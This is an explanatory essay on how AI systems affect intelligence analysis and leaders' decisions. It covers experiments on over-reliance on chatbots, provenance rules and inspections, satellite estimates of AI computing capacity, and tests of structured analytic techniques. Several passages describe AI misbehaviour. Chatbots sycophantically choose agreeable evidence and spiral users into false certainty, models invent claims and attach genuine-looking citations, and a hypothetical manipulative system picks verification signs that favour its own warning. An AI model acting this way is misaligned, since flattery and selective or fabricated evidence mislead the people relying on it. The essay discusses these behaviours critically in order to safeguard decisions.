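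In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had answered correctly. A wrong answer from the chatbot still lowered people's accuracy, even when they had just seen it fail and had good reason to doubt it. People who trusted AI more were easier to mislead, and those who scored higher on a measure of reasoning ability were harder to mislead.

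Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe this behaviour, in which a person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny. It differs from using a calculator, where the person still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. But surrender can be reasonable if the machine is better than the person, as *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) also reports. Right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15, so the chatbot would have raised average accuracy if it had been right more than 37.5 percent of the time, the rate at which the gains and losses cancel out (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15). This calculation treats every error as equally serious, which is appropriate for a quiz but not for a decision to bomb a factory.

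A later experiment found an effect that matters more for intelligence work. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes how people answered questions that the AI usually got wrong. Without AI, they were right 27 percent of the time, and their willingness to admit that they did not know was 44 percent. With AI, the figures fell to 9 and 3 percent. Paying people for accuracy raised these figures only to 16 and 8 percent. An analyst's most useful judgement about a secret plant may be that nobody knows what is inside it, and a fluent AI answer seems to make people much less willing to say so.

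### How agreement raises confidence

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this at Princeton with 557 people recruited online, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot then showed them another sequence that fitted the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

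The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. The sequence 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong, because it fits only the real rule. Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| Chatbot's examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
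|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Users in Batista and Griffiths's experiment became more confident, and very few found the puzzle's rule. Random examples made people much less confident, which was appropriate because most were still wrong. The puzzle was abstract and nothing depended on it, so Batista and Griffiths do not know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about. OpenAI has since released newer models.

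Even sensible users can be misled this way. A person who assumes that a chatbot's examples come from the world at large will treat each one that fits their view as new support for it. That support is circular if the chatbot chose the example because it fitted.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations with a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. To adapt their model to the invented missile plant, suppose that the plant is not making motors and two new pieces of evidence arrive each day, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. The leader starts from even odds and asks every day, in a worried tone, whether production has begun.

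An honest system that passes on one item a day at random would deliver about 8 alarming and 12 reassuring items over 20 days, which should lower the leader's estimate to 16 percent. An agreeable system passes on an alarming item whenever it has one, which is on 64 percent of days. The leader then sees about 13 alarming items and 7 reassuring ones, all of them true. If the leader mistakes them for a random selection, the estimate rises to 92 percent, above the 80 percent threshold for bombing the plant in the earlier example.

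In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's statements also reflect the user's beliefs, which completes a feedback loop. A leader who becomes more alarmed asks more alarmed questions, and the system responds with more alarming evidence. If an anxious analyst had also used the system, the leader might mistake the analyst's report for independent confirmation.

Warning the leader helps only partly. Someone who knew exactly how the system chose its items could correct for it and would end up at about 11 percent, but in practice a user has to guess how often the system is pandering. Chandra and colleagues found that even a perfectly rational user who knew of the danger sometimes became almost certain of something false. Such a user was safer with a system that pandered most of the time than with one that pandered occasionally, because frequent pandering was easier to spot. A system that told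 only the truth misled warned users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. These results come from a simplified model, but they suggest that removing hallucinations would not make an agreeable system safe.

### What officials and analysts say about AI

In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, based partly on interviews with British officials. It found that decision-makers trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and trusted its findings more when other kinds of intelligence supported them. Their technical knowledge varied greatly, and participants repeatedly said that leaders would need to understand the basics before making important decisions on such evidence. These attitudes are sensible, but the Wharton experiments show that people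 can behave very differently when a chatbot gives a fluent answer. The models officials had in mind in 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

In a June 2026 research note in the CIA's journal, Pfaff predicts that analysts will move from interpreting evidence to judging a machine's interpretation of it. Pfaff also worries that junior analysts will have fewer exchanges with mentors, from which they learn judgement, and that AI will push everyone towards the most common interpretation. The note reports no experiment to support these predictions. If Pfaff is right, the damage will appear only after some years, when an agency needs experienced people to challenge a machine and has trained too few.

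### When the leader wants a particular answer

Some leaders want support for a decision they have already made rather than the truth, and analysts whose jobs depend on them may provide that support. Americans disagreed sharply in 2026 about whether the government was removing political bias from intelligence or adding it.

On 20 February the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 reports that failed its standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them among hundreds from the previous decade, and an internal review led by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed. The CIA released redacted versions of three reports, on women's role in white extremist violence, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives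 during the pandemic.

An agency that finds a biased report should correct it, so a retraction is not in itself political interference. But the president appoints the board that chose these reports, and the public cannot judge the 16 the agency did not release. None of the three it released was about a rival's weapons.

Curlee (2026) makes the opposing case in *What They Want to Hear* (Lawfare, July). Julia Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under Joe Biden and Donald Trump. She describes a National Intelligence Council assessment that the Venezuelan government had not directed a criminal gang to enter the United States, which undercut the administration's position in court. Officials pressed the council's acting head to "rethink" the assessment. When he refused, she writes, the director of national intelligence had him removed. Curlee also says that the administration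 fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over bomb damage assessments that contradicted the president. She argues that after such dismissals nobody needs to order analysts to keep quiet, because they have seen what happens to colleagues who reach unwelcome conclusions.

Curlee has a personal stake, because the administration dismissed her too, as PBS's *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence* recounts. Her argument has some independent support. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that an annual survey showed a significant rise in the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis. The survey was voluntary, its results are unpublished, and it is unclear how many people answered.

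The administration says it is restoring objectivity, and Curlee concedes that Ratcliffe's review of the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election found real problems, including a rushed schedule and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. Miltimore defends the revoking of security clearances in *Why those 51 former intelligence officers deserve to lose their security clearances*. He argues that the officers had used their positions to meddle in an election, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. His argument concerns a public letter by former officers, so it does not justify dismissing a serving analyst over an unwelcome assessment.

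Some of the retracted reports may have been biased, but the dismissals may still have frightened analysts. Curlee proposes that Congress require a written reason for every retraction and preserve any dissent. This would help whichever side is right, because later readers could tell whether a retraction was a correction or a punishment.

A language model might include an unwelcome finding that an analyst would leave out to protect their career. But an official can rerun the model without a witness until it gives the desired answer. Curlee writes that in Baghdad in 2005, a general ordered her out of her seat and deleted a graph of rising attacks from her laptop before he briefed the president. If he had been working with a chatbot instead, no analyst would have seen him remove the graph.

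### Is a human in the chain enough?

Governments often respond to worries about AI by promising human review. The 2002 Iraq estimate was wrong even though people worked on it at every stage. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on accidents involving cars, airliners and air defence to warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Whether human review is a real safeguard depends on the reviewer's knowledge, time and freedom to speak.

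A reviewer must know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer and be able to see the evidence behind it. The cadets did well in rounds where they could check the advice against the picture. An officer who receives only a finished report on a secret plant has no picture to check it against. It also helps to know how the system usually fails, but reviewers of a good system see few failures. If one report in a hundred contains a serious error and an officer reads two a week, the officer will meet about one such error a year. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

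Checking also takes time. Officers stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship only when planes were already in the air. If a report makes 50 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to trace to its source, the reviewer needs more than eight hours. An agency that uses AI to produce more reports without adding reviewers will leave less time to check each one.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to object. A reviewer who doubts an alarming AI report may have to contradict both a system with an excellent record and a leader who already believes the report. If the report turns out to be right, the reviewer will be blamed for the delay.

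A reviewer who meets only some of these conditions will miss most errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 70 percent chance of knowing enough to spot an error, a 60 percent chance of having time to look, and a 70 percent chance of speaking up. The reviewer then has a 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29 percent, chance of stopping a wrong report. A second reviewer with the same deadline and the same superior would probably miss many of the same errors.

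Reviewers can also reject accurate reports. If 10 reports in 100 are wrong, this reviewer will catch about 3 of them. If the same reviewer distrusts machines and has a one in ten chance of rejecting an accurate report, they will also wrongly reject about 9 of the 90 accurate reports.

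## Checking a warning against the world

A reviewer who sees only the finished report can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. Leaders learn more, without relying on the AI system to be honest, if someone traces the report's claims to the original evidence, looks for evidence the system has not handled, or asks the rival for access.

### Tracing each claim to its origin

Provenance is the record of where each claim in a report came from. To check it, an analyst takes the few claims the report's judgement depends on and follows each citation back to a document that records an observation, such as a photograph, an intercept or an officer's notes of a conversation. A person then reads that document rather than the AI's summary. Tracing every claim in a long report could take a full working day, but tracing the four or five most important ones should take less than an hour.

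Even a quick reading of documents can settle whether they are genuine. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, partly because of papers that appeared to record a sale by Niger. The United States obtained copies in October 2002 and gave them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, in February 2003. Within weeks, the IAEA's staff compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger and reported that the papers were forged. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

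The analyst should then count the original sources behind the warning rather than the reports it cites. In circular reporting, several reports repeat one source's claim, so it appears to have independent support. If the hypothetical missile warning cites five reports that series production has begun, for example, all five may rely on the same source.

| Report | Where its author got the claim |
|---|---|
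| CIA raw report | The engineer |
| Report from an allied intelligence service | The engineer, who also talks to the ally |
| Newspaper article quoting "Western officials" | Officials who had read the CIA report |
| Think-tank paper | The newspaper article |
| AI-written summary in the agency's archive | The newspaper article and the think-tank paper |

All five reports come from one engineer, who was repeating what a colleague had said. If the engineer's story has a likelihood ratio of 2, as in the earlier example, it raises the chance of series production from 30 to 46 percent. An analyst or AI system that treated the five reports as independent would multiply the odds by 32 and put the chance at 93 percent.

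AI can make circular reporting harder to spot. A model rewords and translates what it reads, so a search for matching text may not reveal that two reports share an origin. It may also retrieve a summary it wrote earlier and cite it as further support. Agencies can prevent that by marking machine-written text in their archives and never counting it as an original source.

Because of secrecy, even analysts sometimes can't tell that two reports come from the same source. The CIA and the allied service both conceal the engineer's name, so neither may know that the other is talking to the same person. A leader can ask the two services to compare names privately, since the reports don't include them.

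Five separate origins would still not prove the claim, because the rival may have planted all of them. Leaders also cannot tell from a list of sources what evidence the report left out.

### What the sourcing rules require

American rules already require much of this work. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206, current version 2015) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source, so that readers can find the source. Analysts should cite the most original source available. They should also describe its quality, as Directive 203 requires, in the text or, failing that, in the endnote.

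Another part of the report, the source summary statement, should reveal circular reporting. It explains which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another. ODNI "strongly" encourages this statement but does not require it. A leader who receives an AI-written assessment without one should ask for one written by a person.

The directive also lets an agency send out an urgent report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with the sources within 30 days. A 30-day wait would have been far too long for the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship.

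Federal News Network reported that a newer standard, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, includes instructions for citing AI-generated reporting. According to a guide by Pangea Research, Standard 206-01 treats an AI tool as a source, so analysts must give readers enough detail to judge its output. The citation should record the model's version, prompt and settings, because changing any of them can change the output. When an agency buys data from a reseller, the citation should also name the original owner and describe any changes to the data. ODNI wrote the standard for public and commercial material, so it is less clear what analysts must disclose when a model drafts a report from classified cables.

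A Senate bill would go further by ordering a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would require labels only for AI outputs that inform lethal targeting. The bill assigns the review to the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone was doing that job. The House version would establish the post in law.

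Endnotes help only if they show where a claim came from, because a language model can attach a genuine, relevant-looking document to a claim it made up. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by a group of practitioners for The Cipher Brief, warns that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion. The practitioners' own software stores the source of each item, the step that brought it to an analyst's attention and the analyst's decisions about it, though they concede that their approach has yet to prove itself over a long period. A log of the documents a model opened is still better evidence of its sources than what the model says when asked later.

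### Predicting what else should be visible

Tracing a warning's sources tests only the evidence an agency already has. A leader can also ask what else should be visible if the warning is true, then have a satellite, an inspector or a human source look for it.

To make a solid-fuel rocket motor, workers mix an oxidiser with a rubbery fuel, cast the mixture into a casing and heat it for days until it sets. A plant that makes these motors one after another needs a steady supply of power and chemicals, and it eventually has to ship the heavy motors out. Engineers who know the process could choose four signs and estimate how likely each is to appear over the next six months. The figures here are invented.

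| Sign | Chance if production is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio if seen | Likelihood ratio if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply to the plant rises sharply | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Rail wagons carry motors away | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |
| The rival test-launches the missile at least twice | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.46 |
| The plant places further large propellant orders | 75% | 25% | 3 | 0.33 |

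The leader again starts from 30 percent and gives the AI system's warning no weight. If all four signs appear, the odds rise 120-fold and the probability of production reaches 98 percent. If none appears, the probability falls to 1 percent. If the plant uses more power and orders more propellant, but no motors leave and there are fewer than two test launches, the probability is 38 percent. The leader learns little from this last result, because a plant making trial castings might produce the same pattern.

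Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent once we know whether production is real, but they might not be. A plant making boosters for civilian space rockets would also use more power, order more propellant and send motors out by rail. The engineers need to allow for that possibility, or the four signs will seem like stronger evidence than they are.

A missing sign is stronger evidence when someone has looked for it thoroughly. If the plant ships two motors a month and each wagon stands in the yard for one day, satellite pictures from 11 days spread over six months have about a 53 percent chance of showing a wagon, which the table rounds to 50 percent. Suppose daily pictures would raise the chance of a sighting to 95 percent if production is real, and to 20 percent if it is not, because analysts would also misidentify more wagons. The mixed result would then lower the probability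 of production to 7 percent instead of 38 percent.

Some signs of a weapons programme are easier to fake than others. A rival can place orders it does not need or run empty wagons at little cost, but a successful flight test requires a working missile. Even so, a test does not prove that the rival is producing the missile in quantity, as American analysts learned from the first Soviet ICBM.

Missile engineers who know what the warning claims, but not the evidence for it, should list the signs and set the percentages before anyone starts looking. Officials who want the interceptors should have no part in this. The AI system that wrote the warning should not choose the signs either. A manipulative system could pick some that appear at any busy factory, such as higher power use, or some that it had already found in the archive. An honest but mistaken system might look for whatever fits its conclusion.

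A different team should then collect the evidence. If the agency uses the same AI system to decide which satellite pictures reach its analysts, someone should check a sample of the rejected pictures by hand. The list of signs should be kept secret so that the rival cannot stage them.

### Inspections and questions to the rival

Inspectors can enter production halls that satellites cannot see into. For the IAEA's routine inspections, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples and compare the results with the government's accounts. Between visits, seals and cameras help them detect tampering. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

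Iraq evaded these inspections in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. They did not routinely visit other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium. The fuel accounts were accurate, but they did not cover material and equipment that Iraq had not declared.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's electromagnetic separators only after the 1991 war, when the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider powers. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying the equipment. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in countries that accept it, including access to some undeclared places. Laboratories can also find tiny traces of material on cloth swabs. Iran had refurbished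 a workshop in Tehran before inspectors sampled it in 2003, but the swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium.

Iraq is also the clearest case of inspectors correcting an estimate. Between their return in November 2002 and early March 2003, IAEA teams carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. To find out what the aluminium tubes were for, they interviewed Iraqi staff and studied design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings. They learned from the records why rocket engineers had asked for such precise specifications, which no satellite picture or intercepted order could have shown.

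The IAEA has no authority over ordinary missile production, so inspectors could enter the invented plant only under a separate agreement. One precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and let each country station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Americans lived beside the plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked outgoing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile.

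Governments can also exchange data. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange figures on their long-range nuclear forces twice a year and to allow short-notice inspections. Giving a false figure for a named base is riskier than making a boast like Khrushchev's, because one inspection can expose it.

A leader can ask a rival for access to a suspected site even when no treaty requires it. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and mostly empty set of tunnels, unsuitable for the type of reactor the officials had feared.

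A rival's refusal to allow a visit to a military site is only weak evidence that it is making new missiles there, because most governments guard such sites anyway. If 90 percent of rivals with a production line would refuse a visit, and 70 percent of those without one would too, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Agreement has a ratio of 0.33, so it would lower the probability of production from 30 to about 13 percent even before the visit took place.

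### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and count missiles, but military software may leave them nothing physical to measure. A rival can improve the targeting software in its drones and copy the new version to thousands of them without changing how they look. AI programmes are still partly visible, because developers train and run large models in data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling.

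Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI, used commercial satellite pictures to study a large site in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much computing equipment a building can support. They estimated that four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They left out nearly identical buildings nearby that had few cooling towers and probably did not hold powerful AI chips.

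The pictures also showed signs that the site was working, including water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours from moving fans. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity in use at 170 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye could not see the chips, so they inferred their number and type from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated that the site had computing capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Huawei's site therefore has about 7 percent as much capacity, or 13 percent at the top of the range. A leader could reject a warning that the two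 sites had equal capacity without knowing the exact number of chips.

Outsiders can use the same method to test a boast. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims that it had reached a gigawatt. By August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site could support 946 megawatts of computing equipment, so such estimates quickly go out of date.

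Measuring a whole country's capacity is much harder. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own estimate, based on tracking over 1,000 facilities, is more than 24 gigawatts. However, they sell such data, so they have an interest in finding fault with other estimates.

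Computing capacity also does not show how a rival uses it. The same chips could run a shopping assistant, forecast the weather or train a model to find weaknesses in an enemy's radar network. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its computing power without more information, such as records that identify cloud companies' customers.

Satellite images cannot show improvements in algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run models. If Huawei's engineers secretly found a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, their site could do about 73 percent as much training as Colossus 2 could with ordinary methods, but its cooling towers would look the same. Satellite images also cannot show a finished model that a laboratory has decided not to release.

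The signs used to check a warning about a missile plant would help much less with one about a secret AI weapon. Higher power use might show that a data centre was busy, but not what it was running. There may be no rail traffic to watch, and engineers can test the software on their own computers. Chip purchases are more useful, because training the largest models takes a great many chips. A country without enough chips, at home or rented abroad, probably cannot train such a model, but it might adapt a smaller existing one for military use.

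### The renewed value of human sources

People inside a laboratory may know about an algorithm or an unreleased model that no satellite can detect. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues that such human sources will become more valuable as AI spreads. He now works at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, where his work included recruiting and handling spies.

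Part of the argument is that as AI makes it cheaper to collect and analyse satellite pictures and other technical intelligence, more countries will be able to do it well. An agency's advantage over its rivals will then come more from secrets that only a person can supply, such as leaders' intentions or information on computers with no outside connection.

Mulligan also expects digital evidence to become less trustworthy. He imagines a rival that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An agency could intercept them all without knowing which to believe, but a human agent who knew that a particular call had taken place could identify it as real, even without knowing what was said. Agents can also pass on information in person or leave it at a hidden spot, so it doesn't have to travel over a network where someone could alter it.

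Human sources can lie, however. Curveball invented his story without AI, which now makes lying easier. Mulligan warns that a dishonest agent could give a language model the names of colleagues, details of their work and the agent's own past reports, then ask for plausible new secrets. The agent could also produce matching photographs and documents, which used to require help from an intelligence service.

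Agencies will also find it harder to meet their sources, because cameras and AI can follow known intelligence officers and pick out unusual behaviour from years of recordings. Even an officer who reaches a good source may not recognise what the source knows. Mulligan wants all officers who meet sources to learn the basics of AI, so that they notice when someone mentions the performance of an unreleased model or an incident in which developers lost control of one.

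Mulligan's article recommends what agencies should do but does not measure how well human sources perform, and a former officer may be inclined to value them highly. The case for human sources is still strong for AI programmes because the alternatives reveal so little. Technical evidence can also help to test a source. If an engineer claimed that Huawei's site had trained a model using the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips in November 2026, that figure would be more than three times the top of Cottier and Bye's range, and the agency would have good reason to ask where the other chips were.

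## Checking the reasoning

Analysts can draw a wrong conclusion from genuine evidence, as some did from Soviet missile tests in 1959 and Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002. Intelligence agencies teach structured techniques meant to catch such errors, and AI researchers have tried similar techniques on language models.

### Questioning assumptions and comparing explanations

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down everything that must be true for their judgement to hold, including points so obvious that nobody has argued for them. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what would follow if it were wrong, and what evidence would show that it was wrong. In the invented missile warning, one assumption is that each missile needs only one motor. In the missile-gap estimates, analysts assumed that a country with a working intercontinental missile would soon deploy it widely. An analyst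 who questioned this assumption might have considered whether Soviet leaders would field only a few missiles and wait for a better design.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a more elaborate technique called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) describe the steps in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. Analysts draw a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They mark whether each piece is consistent with each explanation, and give little weight to evidence that fits them all. They choose the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour. Finally, they test how much the conclusion depends on their assumptions and list future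 signs that would support or undermine it.

The table below applies the method to the missile gap. It compares three hypotheses about the Soviet force at the end of 1961: a crash programme with several hundred missiles on launchers, a steady deployment of about 100, and a token deployment of a few missiles while engineers finished a successor. The percentages are invented. Each is the chance of finding a given piece of evidence in 1959 if the hypothesis is true.

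| Evidence in 1959 | Crash programme | Steady deployment | Token deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful missile test, then Sputnik | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Khrushchev's boast of mass production | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Factories able to build hundreds of missiles | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Only a few flight tests | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| No missile base in the U-2 photographs | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The first three rows fit every hypothesis equally well, although they include the most alarming evidence. The test and the factories showed what the Soviet Union could do, not what it had decided to do. Khrushchev had at least as much reason to boast if he had almost no missiles as if he had hundreds.

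The small number of flight tests helps most in choosing between the hypotheses, because engineers would normally test a missile many times before putting hundreds into service. The photographs help only a little, because the U-2 had flown over so few of the likely sites that it could have missed even a large force.

Under Heuer's rule, an analyst would probably count the flight tests as evidence against a crash programme and find nothing clearly against the other two hypotheses. The method would then leave those two tied, one with about 100 missiles and the other with a handful.

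Bayes' rule can break the tie, but the result depends on the starting probabilities. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence raises the probability of a token deployment to 55 percent and leaves a steady deployment at 35. But American analysts expected a steady deployment. If they had started with 60 percent for a steady deployment, 30 for a crash programme and 10 for a token force, the same evidence would have raised the probability of a steady deployment, the wrong hypothesis, to 71 percent.

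The table shows what evidence to look for next. Suppose the photographs had covered most of the likely sites and revealed no base. That result would have had a 1 percent chance under a crash programme, 10 percent under steady deployment and 70 percent under token deployment. Even analysts who had started by expecting a steady deployment would then have put the chance of a token force at about 62 percent. Satellites began to supply that kind of coverage in 1961.

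This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, because it includes the hypothesis that turned out to be true. If nobody in 1959 had thought of a token deployment, no way of scoring the table would have revealed it.

### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Dhami and her co-authors tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had about 14 months' experience on average. They randomly chose half to take a half-day course in it and trained the others only after the experiment. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. The right answer was a tribe with a 46 percent probability.

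| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |

The difference in accuracy could easily have been due to chance, and guessing would have scored 25 percent. The trained analysts were more careful in some respects, but Heuer's method has no instructions for using base rates, and most of the analysts ignored each tribe's share of the population. This was a serious omission because, without those shares, the smallest tribe, with 5 percent of the population, looks about as likely as the right one.

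Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment tested the method as analysts use it after a short course. Strict use might give different results. The puzzle was also much tidier than real intelligence work, with exact percentages and no deception. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help under easy conditions is unlikely to help under harder ones.

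Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts had given and again found no gain in accuracy from the method. But the average error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts.

Other experiments have also been discouraging. One used a scenario based on American intelligence about Iraq's weapons to test the version of the method that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts. The method had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on people's judgements of whether information was credible. In a legal version with 191 law students, both those who had learned the method and those who had only read about cognitive bias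 tended to look for evidence that might clear the suspect. A review of six experiments concluded that the method had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, and advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Most of these experiments were small, so they can't rule out a modest benefit.

Analysts may also need the method less than Heuer thought. In a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone. Nearly all who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Just nine people counted only the contrary evidence, as Heuer recommends, and only three of them changed their answer.

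There is some evidence for structured techniques more generally. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites a RAND Corporation study which found that intelligence reports using them covered a broader range of possible outcomes. This helps a leader who needs to know what else might happen, but it does not show that the reports' main judgements were more accurate. The leader can still use a table of hypotheses to see which alternatives the analysts considered and to ask which evidence distinguishes them.

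### Israel's devil's advocate unit

A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the prevailing view. *Analytical Tradecraft* (Marchio, 2023), an article in the CIA's journal, traces the title to an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century. The article covers American efforts to set up a devil's advocacy programme in the 1970s, after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in the war of October 1973.

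Israeli intelligence had many warning signs before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but its analysts kept assuming that war was unlikely. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a unit inside military intelligence to challenge such assumptions. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "on the contrary".

Fifty years later the unit did what its founders had intended. In the weeks before Hamas, which ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the unit's head disputed the prevailing view that the group wanted to keep the peace. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent written warnings to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an intelligence meeting on the 26th and again the next day before the head of military intelligence.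 He argued that Hamas would "soon" start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations.

The officer gave this account in a letter he wrote two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. But he gave the dates and said that his notes had gone to many people, so others could check his account. By his own description, his warning was also vague about timing.

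Israeli leaders also had more specific evidence. Hanauer and Connell report that military intelligence had captured a detailed Hamas attack plan, which officials dismissed as aspirational. Border sentries had reported people examining the fence with maps and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. One senior commander threatened a sentry with court-martial if she kept talking about it. No senior leader is known to have asked for a sceptical review until the early hours of 7 October, after aides had woken the chief of staff.

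The unit had become weak by then. Hanauer and Connell say it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, but they doubt that more staff would have persuaded the leadership. A former Israeli deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, blames the unit's structure. Its head was supposed to criticise the assessments of the chief of military intelligence, but he reported to that chief, who could influence his promotion. The staff also relied mainly on summaries that other analysts had filtered. The former minister wants an independent body with access to raw intelligence and a legal duty to report to ministers and parliament. That would address the problems with access and promotion, but ministers could still ignore the body's warnings.

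Leaders also have good reason to discount a devil's advocate's objections, because the advocate's job is to object. Suppose 20 percent of assessments are wrong, and an advocate objects to 95 percent of those and 90 percent of the correct ones. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong only from 20 to 21 percent. The leader can learn much more from the advocate's evidence than from the objection itself. An objection is also more informative when the advocate is free to agree with the analysts.

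### Rival teams

A competing team makes its own assessment from the same evidence. The CIA tried this in 1976 with Team B, which had the access and attention that the Israeli unit lacked. But officials had chosen known critics of the CIA's estimates, so the team's alarming conclusion gave leaders little new information.

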